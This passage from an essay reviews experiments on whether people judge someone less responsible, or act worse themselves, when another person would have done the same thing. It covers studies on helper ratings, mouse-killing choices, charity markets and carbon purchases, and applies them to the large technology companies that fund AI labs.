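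Wu and Gerstenberg's counterfactual replacement model starts by imagining that the carpenter who helped had said no. The village then asks its other carpenters one by one, and each has some chance of saying yes. The ship fails only if they all refuse, so the chance of finding a replacement is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where n is the number of other carpenters, p₁ is the chance that the first would agree, and so on. The higher this chance, the less responsible the model makes the carpenter who helped. Three other carpenters who would each agree 25% of the time give a 58% chance of a replacement. If each would agree 75% of the time, the chance is 98%.

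In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online rated craftspeople, and another 50 rated gears in a machine that needed one gear of each colour. Each craftsperson or gear had between zero and three possible replacements. Wu and Gerstenberg did not tell participants how likely a replacement was to agree, so the researchers estimated the likelihood that best fitted the ratings, which was 40% for craftspeople. With that figure, the model gives these ratings.

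| Other people who could do the job | Chance of a replacement | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88 |
| 1 | 40% | 77 |
| 2 | 64% | 70 |
| 3 | 78% | 66 |

These predictions typically missed the average rating by less than two points. A helper with one possible replacement lost 11 points, but a third replacement took away only four more. If a replacement had been certain, the model would still rate the helper at about 60, two thirds of an irreplaceable helper's rating. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives about five sixths of the irreplaceable helper's rating. People therefore seem to hold replaceable helpers somewhat less responsible, but not to excuse them completely.

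The first experiment could not show that people were thinking about replacement. They might simply have given lower ratings when they saw more people in the village, and Chockler and Halpern's score also falls by less with each extra backup. So in the second experiment, with 100 new participants, Wu and Gerstenberg also varied how busy the possible replacements were. A craftsperson with four colleagues who had time to help got an average rating of 63, against 70 for one whose four colleagues were all busy. For craftspeople, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings, compared with 0.78 for a version that only counted the replacements. For gears, the two versions did about equally well.

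The third experiment, in which 100 Stanford students also saw how busy the actual helper had been, produced a result that the model had not predicted. Participants tended to hold a helper more responsible if he had been likely to help from the start, clearly so for gears and less consistently for craftspeople. An older theory, counterfactual potency, implies the opposite. It multiplies the chance that the helper might not have acted by the chance that nobody else would have stepped in, so a determined killer is less responsible than one who hesitated, because it is harder to imagine the determined killer not acting.

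The replacement model ignores the helper's own availability, so Wu and Gerstenberg added a term for it. With that term, the correlation for craftspeople was 0.92, compared with 0.63 for counterfactual potency. Participants' comments suggest that they drew conclusions about the work itself from the craftsperson's availability. Some thought a busy craftsperson would put in less effort, while others took being busy as a sign of skill.

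Some people gave no discount. A rule that equal contributions deserve equal responsibility best fitted the ratings of 45 of the 150 participants who rated craftspeople across the three experiments. One wrote that the helpers "all had the same importance".

### What the ratings leave out

Every ship was a success, so participants were giving credit, not blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for harm but did not test it. They cite a 2020 study by Gantman and colleagues in which people held the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out, possibly because the second person was easier to replace. They also cite evidence that people blame bad acts more strongly than they praise good ones, so the size of the discount might differ for blame.

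The similar results for gears are another reason for caution. Nobody morally blames a gear, so participants were probably judging how much each part contributed to the result. A hyperscaler could take this as evidence that people see it as a smaller cause of the race, but unlike a gear, it can ignore a risk, and it would still have to answer for doing so.

*Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2025) corrects the original paper's claim that participants were randomly assigned to two groups. In each experiment, the first 50 people rated craftspeople and the next 50 rated gears. This makes differences between the two groups less reliable, but it does not much affect the main finding, because each participant rated both helpers who were easy to replace and helpers who were not.

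The formula also assumes that the possible replacements decide independently, which is doubtful for large investors. Suppose Google and Amazon each had a 30% chance of funding OpenAI if Microsoft refused. The formula gives a 51% chance that at least one would have. But both companies would have been looking at the same lab with the same weaknesses. If they would always have reached the same decision, the chance is only 30%.

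Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, ran three experiments on groups in which some members could affect what others did. Participants held members more responsible if they could influence others, and more responsible still if they knew what effect they might have. If people judge companies in the same way, replaceability may reduce a funder's blame by less when its name reassures other investors.

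### Mice, money and the chance of making a difference

Behavioural experiments have tested whether people act worse when they think someone else would do the same. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants €10 to let a mouse die. According to *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), 45.9% accepted when they decided alone and 75.9% accepted in a market where they traded with other participants.

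Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir got a similar result when they replicated the experiment, but thought Falk and Szech had misread it. The traders had made their choice many times, while the people deciding alone had made it once. When both groups repeated the choice, the difference disappeared. Ziegler and colleagues later found a difference even when both groups made the choice equally often. Over four rounds, 89% of traders gave up a charity donation at least once for no more than it was worth, compared with 59% of people deciding alone.

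This dispute has little bearing on the replaceability defence. Markets differ from private decisions in several ways, and each person in these markets could trade only once, so some refusals did reduce the number of trades.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, designed a more direct test. In Bonn, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others had chosen. Each person who chose the money got €10, but eight mice died if even one member of the group chose it. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. At least one person in every group took it, so all the mice in the group version died.

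The researchers explain the increase with a simple calculation. Taking the money guarantees €10, while refusing saves the mice only if the seven others also refuse. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of that should expect refusing to prevent a quarter of the harm. If they care only about results, refusing is worthwhile only if the deaths matter to them more than four times as much as €10. Each person who takes the money also makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal would save the mice, which gives the others more reason to take it too.

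Consistent with this explanation, participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were much more likely to take the money. Selfish people might have convinced themselves afterwards that they could not have made a difference, so in a second experiment the researchers paid uninvolved observers for accurate estimates. The observers' average estimate was close to the participants' own. About 18% of those who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing refused anyway.

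The second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People could take €10 for themselves or let €15 go to the charity. In the groups, one selfish choice destroyed the whole €120 donation. In some groups everyone decided at once, while in others members decided in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. The researchers then surprised participants with another round.

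| Share who took the money | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 40% | About 40% |
| Groups deciding all at once | 58% | 71% |
| Groups deciding in turn | 72% | 86% |
| First person to decide in those groups | 43% | 77% |

In the first round, the people who decided first behaved much like people deciding alone. Most of those who refused saw the donation destroyed anyway, and in the second round more than three quarters of first movers took the money. Once someone had destroyed the donation, people who decided later almost never refused, with only 8 of 153 doing so in the first round.

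Microsoft in 2019 was in some ways like the first person in the line, and a company that joined OpenAI's 2026 funding round was like one of the last. But this comparison makes the late investor look better than it should, because late selfish choices in the experiment did no further harm, while late investment can still speed up the AI race.

### Markets where anyone could take the whole trade

Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in a market with five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The first trades were very profitable, but the last ones gave the buyer and seller only 20 cents to share.

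In one version each person could make up to three of the 15 possible trades, so anyone who held back reduced the total. In another version each person could make all 15, so others could make any trades that one person refused. Each version had 100 participants and the same prices and costs. When traders could replace one another, 83% tried to make trades that brought tiny profits, compared with 32% when they could not. The market with replaceable traders also traded about as much as it would have if everyone had been completely selfish.

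Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the result arose because a few selfish people did most of the trading. They formed some groups entirely of people with middling concern for the charity, and these groups traded just as much.

The researchers also changed traders' beliefs about one another. They showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 of the ten traders had been active at a certain point, and showed others figures from a session in which none had been. Traders who saw the higher figure were more active. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between beliefs and behaviour, because the researchers chose which figures each group saw.

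Besides having the excuse, traders may have traded because refusing would hand the profit to someone less scrupulous, which may seem unfair. Falk and colleagues also note that some members of their groups may have taken the money because they expected others to do so. Companies that fund a lab to keep it from a rival may have similarly mixed motives.

### Why the studies disagree about social norms

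Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, found less support for the excuse that someone else would otherwise have done the same. A 2017 version with the same title reported that people were more willing to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so, but not when a social norm clearly condemned the act. The published version is more cautious, and describes the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the effect.

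Participants in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments believed in a norm against taking the money, even though they broke it. Across all sessions, 841 of 1,022 people rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF. People judged trading slightly less harshly than making the same choice alone, but no less harshly when traders could replace one another than when they could not.

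The difference probably comes from how much people saw of others' behaviour. Ziegler's traders met the same nine people over four rounds and could see the donations disappear whatever they did. In Falk and colleagues' groups, selfish choices also became more common after people learned the result of the first round. A norm may restrain people who face the choice once but not those who have watched others ignore it. As far as the published results show, no study has tested this explanation by varying both the norm and the amount of experience in one experiment.

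The evidence outside markets is also mixed. Ziegler and colleagues mention a 2020 voting experiment by Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans in which making people less pivotal had no consistent effect.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried to settle the disagreement by studying everyday purchases. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between a cheap product with high carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions. For a random fifth of participants, the researchers carried out one of the choices by either paying the participant the price difference or donating to a charity that cuts emissions.

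Some participants read that if they did not buy the polluting product, someone else might. This raised the share who chose a flight over a train by 5.5 percentage points. It also raised the share who chose an ordinary shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though this result is statistically weaker. It had no clear effect on choices between apples from New Zealand and Germany. Another excuse, that the product might otherwise go to waste, had about twice the effect on flights and shirts and also led more participants to choose the more polluting apples.

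In this experiment the replacement excuse was untrue of the real stakes, because nobody else could cancel a participant's donation. Each person whose choice the researchers carried out alone decided whether their donation went ahead. Even so, a sentence about other buyers changed some people's choices. It also made participants think that more people would choose the flight, and that buying the ordinary shirt was more acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues found no such shift between their markets, perhaps because they changed the rules without offering anyone an excuse in words. The German results are preliminary, and the effects are small.

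### Mistakes about what others will do

People often misjudge how replaceable they are. Danzer and Holzmann's participants thought on average that 53% of the others would choose the flight, but only 35% did. In December 2025, the researchers registered a follow-up experiment to test whether correcting these mistakes changes what people buy. A company that assumes its rivals are ready to invest could be making the same mistake.

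Falk and colleagues found the opposite error. Their participants were fairly accurate about how many others would take the money, but greatly overestimated the chance that all seven others would refuse. In the charity experiment about 42% of people refused, so the chance that all seven others would refuse was roughly 0.2%. People find it hard to multiply several probabilities, and the mistake grows with the number of possible replacements.

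People have much more reason to think their choice matters when only a few others could replace them. Falk and colleagues used their estimates of how much participants cared about the mice to predict behaviour in groups of other sizes. In a group of eight, behaviour should settle with nearly everyone who cares only about results taking the money. In a group of three, it could settle at any of three points, with about 14%, 66% or 86% taking it. If people expect others to refuse, each has a 74% chance of being pivotal and most refuse, but if they expect others to take the money, that chance falls to about 2% and most take it.

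This is a calculation, not an experiment, but three is also the number of hyperscalers that fund the two labs. The calculation suggests that their expectations of one another could matter as much as their own concern about the risks. A company that tells the public its rivals would certainly have invested also leads the others to expect less restraint.

### How people blame and how they should

The ratings and choices show how people judge and act, but people can be wrong, and many accept bad excuses, especially their own. Philosophers do treat reactions to imagined cases as some evidence about ethics, so a defender of Microsoft could argue that the discount for replaceability in Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments deserves some weight. Participants in those experiments had nothing to gain from the discount, unlike the people who took money in the other studies.

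But the discount was partial, and nearly a third of those who rated craftspeople gave none. Ziegler's traders still rated trading as inappropriate even when someone else would have traded. If these results count as moral evidence, they support the claim that a replaceable funder deserves somewhat less blame, but not that it deserves no blame or that being replaceable makes the funding right.

People can also believe that someone else would have done the same thing and still reject this as an excuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding its huge losses. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

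Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations give individuals clear responsibility, because people behave worse when they can hide behind a group. This is a reason to blame replaceable funders regardless of whether they deserve it. If the public accepts the excuse that someone else would have provided the money, more companies may use it. The German study modestly supports this argument, since supplying the excuse was enough to change some choices.

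Replaceability might affect companies more or less than it affected the people in these experiments. The participants in Bonn collected their money in sealed envelopes, so nobody else knew what they had chosen, whereas a billion-dollar investment attracts journalists and regulators. Companies also have months to find out what their rivals would do. But executives have a duty to shareholders that the participants did not have, and each member of a board may think that the others would approve the deal anyway. We would learn more about the hyperscalers from an experiment on managers making decisions for a firm, with rivals whose offers they could investigate, than from another experiment with mice.
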